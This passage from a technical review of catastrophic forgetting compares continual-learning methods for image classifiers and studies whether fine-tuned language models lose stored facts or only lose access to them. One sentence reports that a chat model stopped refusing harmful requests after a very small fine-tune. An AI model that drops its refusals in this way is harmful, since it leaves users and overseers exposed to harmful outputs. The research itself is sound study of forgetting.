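LwF came closest to the ensemble, which forgets nothing. It stores a copy of the earlier network but no images. Replay with 100 stored images per class, a fifth of the data, did about as well, given standard errors of 1.5 to 2 points.

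MAS and replay with 20 images per class reduced relative forgetting in the representation, but their gains on the unseen task were about the same as with plain fine-tuning. Hess and colleagues suggest that these networks forgot less partly because they learned less from each task. Davari and colleagues found the same trade-off with Elastic Weight Consolidation. With a strong penalty, it preserved ImageNet accuracy better than the other methods but reached only 38.3% on a later bird species task, compared with 54.5% for plain fine-tuning.

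PackNet forgot nothing, but its representation was the least useful for the unseen task. Each task has its own mask, so the representations differ greatly between tasks, and features learned for one task help little with another.

A network trained with replay ended only slightly ahead of a twin trained on every task but one when both were compared on the task the twin had missed, even with 100 stored images per class. LwF kept more task-specific information. Hess and colleagues infer that a network with replay still loses whatever it cannot learn from the stored images and the new tasks together. The separability that Lanzillotta and colleagues observed may therefore be partly relearned from the buffer rather than preserved from the original training. Their experiments did not include a twin network to distinguish the two.

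LwF's advantage may not last over very long task sequences. When Davari and colleagues trained networks on 200 small tasks, new readouts for the first task were eventually as accurate with plain fine-tuning as with LwF.

### Class means

A class-mean classifier replaces the readout weights with the average representation a_c of each class c, computed by passing a few stored examples of the class through the current backbone. It assigns a new image x to the class with the smallest ‖h(x) − a_c‖. When the backbone changes, recomputing the averages updates the classifier.

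Davari and colleagues used five examples per class, which they kept out of training on later tasks. Average accuracy over ten CIFAR-100 tasks was 53.9%, compared with 35.5% for plain fine-tuning with its own heads. Replaying five images per class reached 54.8%, but took about twice as much computation during training. The whole improvement over fine-tuning can't be attributed to the class means, because Davari and colleagues also trained their network with a contrastive loss instead of cross-entropy.

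The average of five examples is still a rough estimate of the class mean. If the examples are independent draws, the expected squared distance between their average and the true class mean is the class's total variance divided by five. Using all 500 training images would make this expected squared distance a hundred times smaller.

### Correcting the last layer

Wu and colleagues proposed a smaller repair, bias correction (BiC), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019). They found that a shared last layer is heavily biased towards new classes. After ordinary training with stored images, their method freezes the whole network and fits two numbers, α and β, that adjust the new classes' scores. *Class-incremental Learning using a Sequence of Partial Implicitly Regularized Classifiers* (2021) gives the correction as

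q_k = αo_k + β for new classes, and q_k = o_k for old ones,

where o_k is the original score for class k. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 3 for cat, an old class, and 5 for cow, a new one. With α = 0.8 and β = −1.5, the cow score falls to 2.5 and the network answers "cat".

The method fits α and β on stored images of old classes and images of new classes, all held out of training. Images used to train the backbone would make the old classes look easier to recognise than they are. Neural collapse is another reason to hold out some stored images.

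The correction cannot reorder the old classes among themselves, so it can't undo a rotation that makes the old readout classify cats as dogs. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, with a buffer of 500 CIFAR-100 images, BiC scored 36.0% among all classes, compared with 20.3% for plain replay. It also raised accuracy within the right task from 72.4% to 85.2%, but a positive α never changes the order of classes within a task, so that gain must come from other differences in training. On Tiny ImageNet, with 4,000 stored images, BiC scored 16.0% among all classes, below plain replay's 23.3%.

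Newer versions try to do without stored images. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) transfers correction parameters learned on other datasets. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, at each stage. For every class, it stores the mean and variance of each unit and the number of images, or 1,025 numbers for a 512-unit representation. After each stage, it draws artificial representations from a normal distribution with those means and variances, and retrains a head on them for 30 passes. It then uses this head to train the next adapter.

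The stored variances record how much each unit varies, but not how the units vary together. The method predicts with a second head, which is fitted by least squares and has its own stored data. This head learns from representations from each class's own adapter, but the network combines adapters at test time, so the head may not fit the representations it receives. In *LCA*, Tran, Vargas and Than (2026) also start from a pretrained network. They merge what it learns from different tasks into one backbone and add a loss that aligns the classifier with that backbone.

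Resetting a readout can also help a network learn new tasks, a separate goal from recovering old answers. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained language models on about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of medical text, after which the models learned unrelated tasks more slowly. The training signal reaches the backbone through the readout, and the changed readout transmitted less of it. Restoring the readout's original weights before training on a new task recovered some of the lost ability to learn. Ren and colleagues present this as a test of the mechanism, not a practical method, because it does not try to preserve what the model learned from the medical text.

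### Backward feature projection

Backward feature projection protects the representation while leaving it free to move. Gu and colleagues add a penalty,

‖A h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖,

where h_old comes from a saved copy of the network and the matrix A learns alongside the new backbone. As with Kim and colleagues' representation discrepancy, a rotation can leave the penalty at zero, but a projection that merges old classes cannot.

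If A h_new(x) equals h_old(x), and a readout with weights w separated two old classes, then a readout with weights Aᵀw gives the same scores in the new representation and still separates them. New classes can use the directions that A ignores. There is room for them, because even a network trained on all 100 CIFAR-100 classes together needed only about 80 of its 512 directions for good accuracy.

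The guarantee holds only for images on which the match is good. Without a buffer, the method can apply the penalty only to new images, so the features of old images may still change in other ways. Even so, on CIFAR-10, backward feature projection without stored images gave new readouts about the same accuracy as DER++, a strong replay method.

Letting A adapt also helped. With DER++ and 500 stored CIFAR-100 images, accuracy among all classes was 47.5% with a learned linear A, 43.8% when the new representation was forced to equal the old one, and 38.9% with neither penalty. A nonlinear map did no better than the linear one.

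Adding backward feature projection to plain replay, with the same buffer, raised accuracy by 7.4 points when the network chose only among the right task's classes, but by only 2.2 points when it chose among all 100 classes. The better representation helped the network tell apart classes within a task, but most errors between tasks remained.

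## Do fine-tuned language models lose old knowledge or lose access to it?

A fine-tuned language model can stop giving old answers while it still holds nearly all the facts behind them. Experiments on invented biographies show this most clearly. The evidence is weaker for skills such as classifying sentences, because a few examples may teach the skill again, and the model may have had most of the skill before it was trained on the old task.

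Language models require other tests besides the diagnostic readout. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it uses the same readout for every task, with one row of weights per token in the vocabulary. Replacing that readout to repair one task would disturb all the others. In some models, the readout also shares its weights with the input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. Many layers also help retrieve a fact, so a fault in an early layer can stop the fact from reaching the last layer, where a new readout gets its input.

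Researchers therefore also change the prompt, retrain the whole model for a while, or swap parts between models. Changing the prompt leaves the weights alone, so an ability that returns must have been in the model already, unless the new prompt gives the answer away. A new prompt that fails proves little, since another might have worked. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* included prompt changes in its tests.

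### Half the questions bring back the other half

Zheng and colleagues controlled every fact that a small language model learned. They invented 200,000 people and gave each one a random birthday, birth city, university, subject and employer, plus the city where that employer is based. Starting from random weights, they first trained the model on biographies of 100,000 of these people. They then trained it to answer questions about people from the same group, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" This was the old task, and it taught the model how to answer but no new facts. For the new task, the model had to answer the same kinds of question about 20,000 people who were not in the biographies, so it had to learn the facts as well.

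Within 150 steps of training on the new task, performance on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At 48 questions per step, the model had seen at most 7,200 of the new task's 120,000 questions. The 10% is the average probability the model gave to the first token of the right answer, which is little better than guessing. Of the 300 universities, 115 have names starting with "University of", and a birthday starts with one of only twelve months. A model with no information about a person could therefore average about 8% over the six kinds of question.

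To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout training, fine-tuned each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. This time they counted only completely correct answers. The checkpoint from step 150 scored nearly 100%. The one from the end of the new task, at step 62,500, scored 96%, although without this retraining it answered only 11% of the old questions correctly.

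The test is convincing because of the split. Retraining on a question may simply teach its answer, so a recovery on the retrained half would prove nothing. But these facts are random, and one person's birthday says nothing about another's. If the model had lost the facts in the unseen half, practice on the other half could not have brought them back. (Colleagues at one company do share a work city, but that helps only a model that still has each person's employer.)

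The retraining wasn't especially brief, though. The old task covered at least 50,000 people, so one pass through half of its questions takes more than 3,000 steps of the same size, about twenty times as many as the model needed to lose the answers. The result shows that the facts were still in the weights, but not that a handful of examples would restore access to them.

The drop also appeared with a different optimiser and, though later, with much smaller learning rates, so instability at the start of training does not explain it. The drop nearly vanished when each new task covered only 20 people. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model can learn so few facts without changing its weights much.

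### When retraining teaches instead of reveals

Testing on unseen items can distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning for random facts but not for skills, because examples of a skill teach a rule that also covers new cases. Zheng and colleagues report that a chat model stopped refusing harmful requests after a very small fine-tune, and that its refusals returned almost completely after a similarly small fine-tune on other requests. They count this as spurious forgetting too. But a few examples of refusing might teach almost any instruction-following model to refuse. Ruling this out would require giving the same examples to a model that never had safety training.

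Suppose a model that has forgotten a skill scores 90% on unseen items after brief retraining, and a model that never learned the skill scores 75% after the same retraining. Only the 15-point difference is evidence of memory. For the biographies, a model that never learned them should score close to zero, so nearly all of the 96% is evidence of memory. Hetherington and Seidenberg's 1989 savings test compared old sums with new ones for the same reason.

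Recovery also doesn't locate the fault, since retraining can change every layer. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) tries to separate true from spurious forgetting by counting any movement of the internal representations beyond a fixed threshold as true forgetting. This rule would misclassify the rotated four-image network, whose representations moved a long way but lost no information. Wang also places the fault mainly in the output layer, whereas Zheng and colleagues trace it to the bottom of the network.

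### Task alignment and frozen layers

According to Zheng and colleagues, the model had lost its task alignment but not its knowledge. During the first 150 steps of training on the new task, the weights moved within nearly the same subspace as when the model learned the old task, and the old task's loss rose steeply. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these steps undid the old alignment. Later steps moved the weights of the bottom layers, including the input embeddings, in directions nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones. On this account, the model learned a second way of answering that worked for questions about the new people but not the old ones.

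They also offer a theorem, meant to show that such updates leave old content intact because they shift the representations almost at right angles to their main direction. It treats the network as a stack of linear layers, each of which adds a small change to its input. The theorem states that

|⟨ΔX, v₁⟩| ≤ O(δ + ε),

where ΔX is the shift in a layer's output, v₁ is a vector of length 1 along the main direction, δ limits the size of the weights and ε limits the size of the updates. But the whole shift has a length of order ε, so its component along any direction is at most that large. The bound would hold even for a shift that pointed straight along v₁. The case for perpendicular movement therefore rests on the measurements.

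If changes at the bottom of the network cause the forgetting, freezing the bottom layers, including the input embeddings, should help. The table compares freezing with other methods on the biographies.

| Training on the new task | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Replay of examples that the model generates itself | 18.9% | 99.9% |
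| Subtracting part of the early weight changes | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Seven bottom layers frozen | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old questions | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old questions | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing quadrupled the accuracy on old questions without any stored data. Part of the gain came from stopping training once accuracy on the new questions passed 99%, which raised the score from 39.7% to 42.5% with eight layers frozen. If the frozen model kept as many facts as the plain one, more than half of them were still inaccessible. The replay rows show that one set of weights can answer questions about both groups of people, so the two tasks don't inherently conflict.

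The best number of layers to freeze depends on the task. On a sequence of eight instruction-following tasks, freezing the bottom three layers of Llama-3-8B raised its average score from 47.4 to 53.2. When the same model had to learn ten batches of edited facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised its accuracy on the edits from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%, evidently because the model needed to change those layers to store the new facts.

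### Swapping readouts between models

*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to the tests used on image classifiers. Kim and Choi taught Llama-3.2-1B to name the relation between two things in a sentence, such as a person and the city where that person died. The 40 relations were split into eight tasks of five, and the model wrote out each answer as text. After plain fine-tuning on one task after another, its average accuracy was 35%.

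Their own method, DeltaHippo, raised this to 72%. After each task, it records the main directions of the inputs to each layer, and during later tasks it limits weight changes along those directions. They can switch this protection on and off for chosen parts of the model, so they can also use the method for experiments.

In one experiment, a model was protected while it learned four tasks and then copied, and the copies learned a fifth task under different conditions. Accuracy on the first three tasks ended at 84% in the copy that stayed protected and fell to 0% in a copy without protection. It also collapsed in a copy with scrambled directions and in one whose unprotected updates were the same size as the protected ones. The protection therefore doesn't work merely by making updates smaller.

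Kim and Choi then fitted a new linear readout to the last layer of each copy. On the first three tasks, the three damaged copies scored 80 to 82 points below the protected copy when generating answers, but their new readouts scored between 4.5 points below and 1.6 points above its new readout. The readout fitted to the protected copy failed when they applied it unchanged to the damaged copies. So the old relations were still linearly separable, but their representations had moved.

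In a related test after all eight tasks, a linear readout scored 77.2% on the earlier tasks with the protected model and 72.0% with the baseline, the original pretrained model, which had never trained on the relations. Most of the separation that a readout finds may therefore come from pretraining. The damaged copies could no longer use a distinction still present in their representations, but this is weak evidence that they retained what they had learned from the old tasks.

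To test whether the backbone or the readout had failed, Kim and Choi trained three versions of the model through five tasks. They protected the whole of one version, only the backbone of another, and only the readout of the third. They then recorded each version's representations for 745 test answers from the first four tasks and ran all three readouts on each set of representations. At every token, they supplied the correct earlier part of the answer, and they counted an answer as correct only if the readout ranked each of its tokens first. The scores are averages over three runs.

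| Representations from | Readout from the fully protected version | Readout from the backbone-protected version | Readout from the readout-protected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully protected version | 80.4% | 43.4% | 80.7% |
| Backbone-protected version | 61.8% | 23.8% | 60.9% |
| Readout-protected version | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The version with a protected backbone scored 23.8% with its own readout and 61.8% with the readout from the fully protected version, so changes to its readout caused much of its failure. They did not cause all of it, because the fully protected version scored 80.4% with that same readout. The 61.8% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. When the backbone was free to change, none of the three readouts worked, but a newly fitted linear readout scored 85.5% in the one run for which Kim and Choi report it.

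Llama-3.2-1B uses the same weights for its readout and its input embeddings, so Qwen3-8B, which uses separate weights, allows a clearer comparison. In a single run of five tasks on Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 83.1% with full protection, 79.2% when only the readout was unprotected, and 18.0% when only the readout was protected. Most of the accuracy loss in that model came from changes in its representations.

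Old and new answers also compete, as they do in an image classifier with a shared head. In the Llama version with a protected backbone, accuracy on one group of old relations rose from 29% to 73% when the model could choose only among the labels in that group. Some relations differ by a single word. After plain fine-tuning on all eight tasks, the model mislabeled 31% of the test sentences from eight earlier relations as near-duplicate relations from later tasks, for example by confusing the city where a person lived with the city where they died.

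Kim and Choi also tried to repair the representations without changing the readout. They used old training data to fit a linear correction that could change each representation along only one direction. In the version with a protected backbone, the correction closed 95% of the gap between the model's own accuracy and that of a newly fitted readout. But a correction fitted to one group of old relations lowered accuracy on another group from 29% to about 20%.

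In the biography experiment, by contrast, retraining on half the questions restored the model's answers to the other half. The linear corrections seem to have taught the model the relations they were fitted to, instead of repairing a fault that all the old relations shared. A shared fault may still exist, because retraining a whole model can fix many things that a small linear correction can't.

### Tokens that the new data never use

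Some of the forgetting begins in the readout rows of tokens that rarely occur in the new data. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) further trained several pretrained models on 40 million tokens of new text, usually Korean, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code. They then repeated the training with chosen groups of weights frozen. If freezing a group reduces forgetting, changes to that group must have contributed to it.

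In five of the six models, freezing the readout weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51%, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the layers between the embeddings and the readout reduced it by only 0.4% to 12%. The sixth and smallest model was unstable at the learning rate used in the comparison.

The explanation starts from the gradient of the loss for one row of the readout. If the model gives token t a probability p_t, the gradient for that token's row is

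(p_t − 1)h when t is the correct next token, and p_t h when it is not,

where h is the current representation. A token that never occurs in the new text is never correct, so every step pushes its row away from whatever h happens to be. Each push is tiny, because p_t is tiny, but the pushes point in similar directions and add up.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, can move a weight with a tiny gradient almost as far as one with a large gradient. It changes each weight by η m/(√v + ε), where m is a running average of the weight's gradient, √v is the gradient's typical size and ε is a small constant. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, a weight with a steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ moves by five sixths of η. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts this to 0.05% of η, but a weight in the middle layers with a steady gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would still move by a sixth of η.

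Han and colleagues therefore raised ε for the readout alone. In seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, this reduced forgetting by 39% to 68%, usually without slowing the new learning. The exception was a model with 410 million parameters, where two of six runs retained little more English and code and also learned less Korean.

The amount of forgetting depended on how many old tokens the new text lacked. For each kind of new text, Han and colleagues counted the share of positions in the old text whose next token occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new one. For the 410-million-parameter model this share was 34% with mathematics, 56% with code and 63% with Korean, and the loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. (The comparison isn't exact, since the learning rate and the old text varied somewhat.)

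Where the damage arises also depends on the new data. When the models were trained on English instructions, freezing the whole readout reduced forgetting by less than 3% in the two models with separate input embeddings. Freezing their feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of every block in the backbone, reduced it by 28% and 40%, but also impaired learning somewhat. Differences in the new data may explain why freezing the bottom layers helped in Zheng and colleagues' study but made both forgetting and learning worse when Han and colleagues tried it on Korean. In Zheng and colleagues' biographies, the old and new answers drew on the same months, cities and universities, so few of the old tokens were missing from the new task.

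Han and colleagues fitted no diagnostic readouts, so we can't tell from their results how much of the forgetting was readout misalignment and how much was information loss, although harmful changes in readout rows resemble misalignment. A rise in loss on English text is also different from a loss of facts, since the model may only be giving every English word a lower probability.

Freezing the rows of absent tokens from the start of training prevented much of the forgetting, but editing them afterwards did not repair it. The rows had drifted partly in a common direction, and subtracting that common drift after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. When Han and colleagues instead subtracted the rest of the change, forgetting grew to between 1.6 and 2.4 times its original size. They infer that the rest of the change had come to compensate for the drift during training.

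## When does hidden knowledge return, and when is it erased?

Hidden knowledge can return without retraining on old examples if the change that hid it starts to interfere with the new task, but it stays hidden if that change keeps helping. In either case, slower weight changes can damage the knowledge itself. Two studies from late 2026 tracked both processes during fine-tuning, one with invented facts and one with an artificial grammar.

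### A collapse that partly reverses

Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of 2,000 people, A and B. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each kind of fact, the researchers randomly split the possible answers in half, using one half for people in A and the other for people in B. Once the transformer recalled every fact, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people and showed it nothing more about A or B.

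When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When they came only from B's half, recall of B stayed high, but recall of A collapsed within about 50 steps. Recall of A partly returned as the transformer learned the new facts, then slowly declined again. In a version with feed-forward layers, it fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93% and later fell to 75%. Without those layers, it fell further, to 12%, and was still only 29% after 1,200 steps.

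The facts that returned must have survived the collapse, because A never reappeared in training. Even when the transformer recalled only 12% of A's facts, it ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of A's facts. Most of its errors came from ranking an answer from B's half above the right one.

*Reawakening knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier recovery of this kind. When the language model Pythia-1B was trained on 100 documents in the same order five times, its loss on a document began to fall before that document appeared again. But Pythia-1B had seen this sequence on earlier passes, whereas nothing in the new biographies repeated.

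### Why all the old facts move together

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler memory that behaves the same way. It links a key, which stands for the subject of a question, to a value, which is the answer. The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction belonging to that fact alone, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the common part comes from the wording, since questions about two people's hometowns differ only in the names.

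The memory computes a hidden state h = W₁k, rescales it to a fixed length, and passes the result to a readout W₂. The rescaling is called normalisation, and transformers do something similar in every block.

Let δ_b be the gradient of the loss on new fact b with respect to its hidden state. A training step changes W₁ by −η times the average of δ_b k_bᵀ over the new facts. It therefore moves the hidden state of an old fact a by

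Δh_a = −η × average over b of (k_b·k_a)δ_b.

Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so k_b·k_a is close to α for every pair of facts. This gives

Δh_a ≈ −ηα δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average of the δ_b. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact a is, so all the old hidden states move the same way.

The shift hides A's facts because every error on the new facts pushes towards B's half of the answers. At first the memory spreads its predictions for new people over both halves, but the right answers are all in B's half.

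Suppose the memory gives Paris a score of 5 and Rome 3, both in A's half, and Tokyo 2, in B's half. If the shift adds 4 to every answer in B's half, Tokyo wins with 6, but Paris still beats Rome. B's facts are largely unaffected because the shift raises the scores of all the answers in their half by similar amounts. Adding the same vector to every hidden state before normalisation also leaves the distances between them unchanged.

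### Why normalisation brings them back

A hidden state can be split into a shared part of length s and an individual part of length σ, at right angles to each other. Normalisation fixes the state's total length, so the individual part's length is limited to a fraction σ/√(s² + σ²) of that total, which is 71% when s equals σ.

Early in fine-tuning, this shrinkage helps the new task because the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers. Weakening them lowers the loss, so s grows. Once the memory has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers. Weakening them now raises the loss, so training reduces s. Because old and new keys both contain μ, this also restores the individual parts of the old facts.

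Palit and colleagues derive the speed of the shift as

ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind)/(s² + σ²)^(3/2),

where d is the number of units. The margin γ_sh measures how far the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the memory's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts. The shared direction can pick out B's half but not an answer within it, so γ_sh soon drops to about zero. The other margin, γ_ind, starts negative, which makes s grow, and turns positive as the memory learns, which makes s shrink. Without normalisation the equation becomes ds/dt = αγ_sh, and no term pulls the shift back.

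The formula assumes that all the new facts have the same s and σ. A fuller version without that assumption matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range. However, Palit and colleagues used margins measured during the run, so the match confirms how the margins drive the shift, but the fuller version doesn't predict the margins themselves.

The collapse comes first because the part shared by all the errors acts on every hidden state with weight α, while each new fact's own error acts on that fact's hidden state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. With α = 0.5 and n = 128, the shared part has 64 times the weight.

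Erosion occurs because the individual parts of the keys overlap slightly, which the approximation ignored. Each old fact therefore also receives small pushes of its own, and nothing reverses them. When the memory got one of A's facts wrong, it gave the answer belonging to the most similar new key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

### Removing the ingredients

The table shows how recall of A changed when Palit and colleagues removed each ingredient from the simple memory.

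| Change to the memory or data | Recall of A |
|---|---|
| None | Collapses, partly recovers, erodes |
| Less shared structure in the keys | Collapses more slowly, until only gradual forgetting remains |
| New answers drawn from both halves | Declines gradually |
| No normalisation | Collapses and does not recover |

When the new answers came from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together almost as far, but this movement pushed the scores towards B's half only a tenth as strongly, so it hid little of the old knowledge. The size of a shift in the representation is therefore a poor guide to how much a network has forgotten, for the same reason that a low CKA score is.

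Preventing recall of A from collapsing did not stop it from eroding. In one experiment, Palit and colleagues removed the shared part of every update to W₁ during training. Recall never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% when they left the updates alone. In another, they replayed 16 of A's 128 facts and tested the rest. The lowest recall rose from 17% to 50%, but final recall rose only from 54% to 62%.

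### Undoing the shift in trained models

Palit and colleagues confirmed from the transformer's scores that a common shift caused its collapse. They averaged the change in the scores over all of A's facts of the same kind and subtracted this average from each fact's scores. In the version with feed-forward layers, this raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%. The same correction applied to everyone in A, so it could not have supplied any one person's answers. But calculating it required the old facts, as fitting a new readout does.

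*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) had found a similar early collapse and described the old knowledge as "erased". It suggested that learning about new people might disrupt the model's attention, which determines the earlier words it draws on, or that new associations might corrupt old ones. In the transformer without feed-forward layers, restoring the weights that control where attention goes removed only 11% of the common shift, while restoring those that control what attention passes on removed 84%. The problem was therefore mostly in the stored associations, but these had moved together and most were still usable.

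Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained language model, OLMo 2 1B, and tracked 422 real facts, of which it could recall 87%. The new facts were either about invented people, with employers and cities assigned at random, or about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

They then edited the weights without using old data. For every weight matrix in the transformer blocks, they calculated the change since fine-tuning began and subtracted its largest component, the top singular direction. This component made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

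| New facts | Step | Old facts, before the edit | Old facts, after it | New facts, before the edit | New facts, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Subtracting a random component of the same size changed nothing. The edit removed much of the new learning, but it recovered more old facts than returning to an earlier point in training would have. When the edited model knew 34% of the new product facts, it recalled 88% of the old facts, compared with 73% for the unedited model at the same stage.

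Recall recovered during training only with the invented people. Palit and colleagues explain that a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model suggests a carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping with the new answers and training never removes the shift. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

The mechanism may not explain the original spurious forgetting experiment by Zheng and colleagues, which drew old and new answers from the same pools. Palit's transformer forgot gradually under that condition, but in Zheng's experiment recall collapsed quickly and barely recovered on its own. The difference might be due to Zheng's separate stage of training on questions.

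### A grammar with deleted rules

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied rules instead of facts. Their artificial grammar starts with one symbol and, in each of four rounds, replaces every symbol with a pair of symbols, producing a sequence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six permitted replacements, which count as synonyms. No pair could stand for two different symbols, so each sequence could be parsed in only one way.

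Luo and colleagues trained a transformer on this grammar, then deleted three of the grammar's six rules for every symbol. They fine-tuned the transformer on sequences that used only the remaining rules. The new data did not explicitly penalise the deleted rules.

To measure behaviour, they had the transformer generate sequences and counted how often these used a deleted rule. To measure the representation, they took a sequence x and rewrote one part of it with a deleted synonym to get Rx. They then calculated

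q = average of ĥ(x)·ĥ(Rx)/d,

where ĥ is the representation near the end of the sequence, with each of its d numbers standardised. A q of about 1 means that the transformer represents the two versions alike. For comparison, they also replaced the symbol with a different one, which should change the representation.

The share of deleted rules in the output quickly fell from about half to almost zero, while q stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Before then, the transformer could still interpret deleted rules in a given text and use them to predict what came next. But it did not generate them again, even when prompted with half a sequence that contained them.

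Rules nearer the top of the hierarchy took longer to disappear from the output. The time grew roughly as r^(ℓ/2), where r is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level. With three rules kept, fourth-level rules took about five times as long to disappear as first-level rules. Luo and colleagues relate this to the size of the first training step, which is smaller for higher levels because those rules affect the next token less directly. They acknowledge that their argument strictly applies only to the first level.

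### Steady pushes and random drift

Changing the learning rate helped identify what drove each process. The experiments used the Adam optimiser, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves about ηt in t steps. If their signs are random, most of the movement cancels and the weight moves only about η√t. Reaching a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second, so cutting the learning rate tenfold multiplies the number of steps by 10 or 100 respectively.

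Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates (η) across a tenfold range. The time to suppress the deleted rules scaled as 1/η, as expected from a steady push. The time until the representation changed scaled as 1/η², as expected from random drift, which arises because each batch of training data gives a slightly different gradient.

They checked this by changing the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was already more than 8 below the highest. The suppression stopped deepening, but the representation decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not what damaged it.

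They also tried weight decay and a pull towards the pretrained weights θ₀, which uses the update θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ). Both have strength λ and take about 1/(ηλ) steps to have their full effect. Neither changed how quickly the deleted rules left the output. Strong weight decay made the representation disappear sooner, while a strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights kept it intact for the whole run. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory of image networks, weight decay also erases old classes that receive no replay.

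A fall in q does not prove that information was lost, since the representations of deleted rules may only have moved. Poor performance by Luo and colleagues' linear readout does not prove it either, because they fitted the readout only to sequences with the remaining rules.

Relearning speed is better evidence of loss. After the transformer's output stopped following the rules, but before the representation decayed, it relearned the upper three levels much faster than an untrained network learned them. From the latest checkpoint, it relearned the lower three levels more slowly than an untrained network did, and only the top level faster. These results come from a single run, and part of the delay came from undoing stronger suppression.

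### French after English-only training

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with a 34-million-parameter transformer trained on documents that mixed English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. It was producing almost no French long before step 100.

A test of the representation compared each sentence with a copy whose words were shuffled. If the two representations become alike, the transformer no longer distinguishes a meaningful sentence from a jumble. For French, this happened only after about 100 steps.

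When bilingual training resumed from step 100, the transformer recovered its French almost immediately. From step 1,000 onwards, recovery took much longer, eventually almost as long as learning French took a transformer trained only on English. This comparison serves the same purpose as the twin networks in the image experiments. It is strong evidence that most French-specific knowledge was eventually lost, although it survived for a while after the transformer stopped writing French. English paired with Turkish gave similar results.

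### Why access returned in one study and not the other

Both studies found a fast loss of access followed by a slow loss of information, but the causes differ. In Palit's experiments with invented people, the shift that hid the old facts eventually interfered with the new ones, so further training reversed it. In Luo's grammar, avoiding the deleted rules remained correct throughout fine-tuning, so nothing in training pushed the model to use them again. The real products in OLMo resemble the grammar in this respect.

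The slow losses also have different causes. In Palit's work, the old facts drifted because their keys happened to resemble those of particular new facts, and this drift slowed as the errors on the new facts shrank. In Luo's work, the noise persisted long after the transformer had adapted because every batch contained a new random sample.

Luo's scaling suggests why a low learning rate η might protect old knowledge even when the network learns the new task equally well. If learning takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, random drift over that time is proportional to η × √(1/η) = √η. A tenfold lower learning rate would then cut the drift to about a third.

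Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same tendency in four pretrained billion-parameter models. At equal loss on the fine-tuning data, higher learning rates led to lower scores on general tests and rotated the main directions of the models' representations further from their starting positions. Like the subspace overlap in image networks, the angle of rotation doesn't measure how much information was lost. In Palit's transformer, a higher learning rate deepened the reversible collapse, so at least part of the extra forgetting can be temporary.

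### When to measure

The result of a single test can depend heavily on when it is run. In Palit's transformer with feed-forward layers, a test at step 30 would have suggested a loss of 47 points, nearly all of it recoverable, while a test at the peak of the recovery would have suggested a loss of 7 points.

*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) reported that networks trained with replay still got worse at old tasks early in training on a new one. Their loss on the replayed examples was already low when the new task began, so those examples at first produced hardly any gradient to counter changes that harmed the old tasks. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that researchers had largely missed such drops because they usually tested only after training on the new task had converged. Recovery with replay is weaker evidence than Palit's result that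 the old knowledge survived, since the network can relearn it from the stored examples.

Luo's results carry the opposite risk. Once a network has stopped producing French, its output looks much the same at step 100 as at step 10,000, although French is easy to recover only at the earlier step. Detecting the difference requires diagnostic readouts or relearning tests at several checkpoints, including some long after the network has learned the new task.

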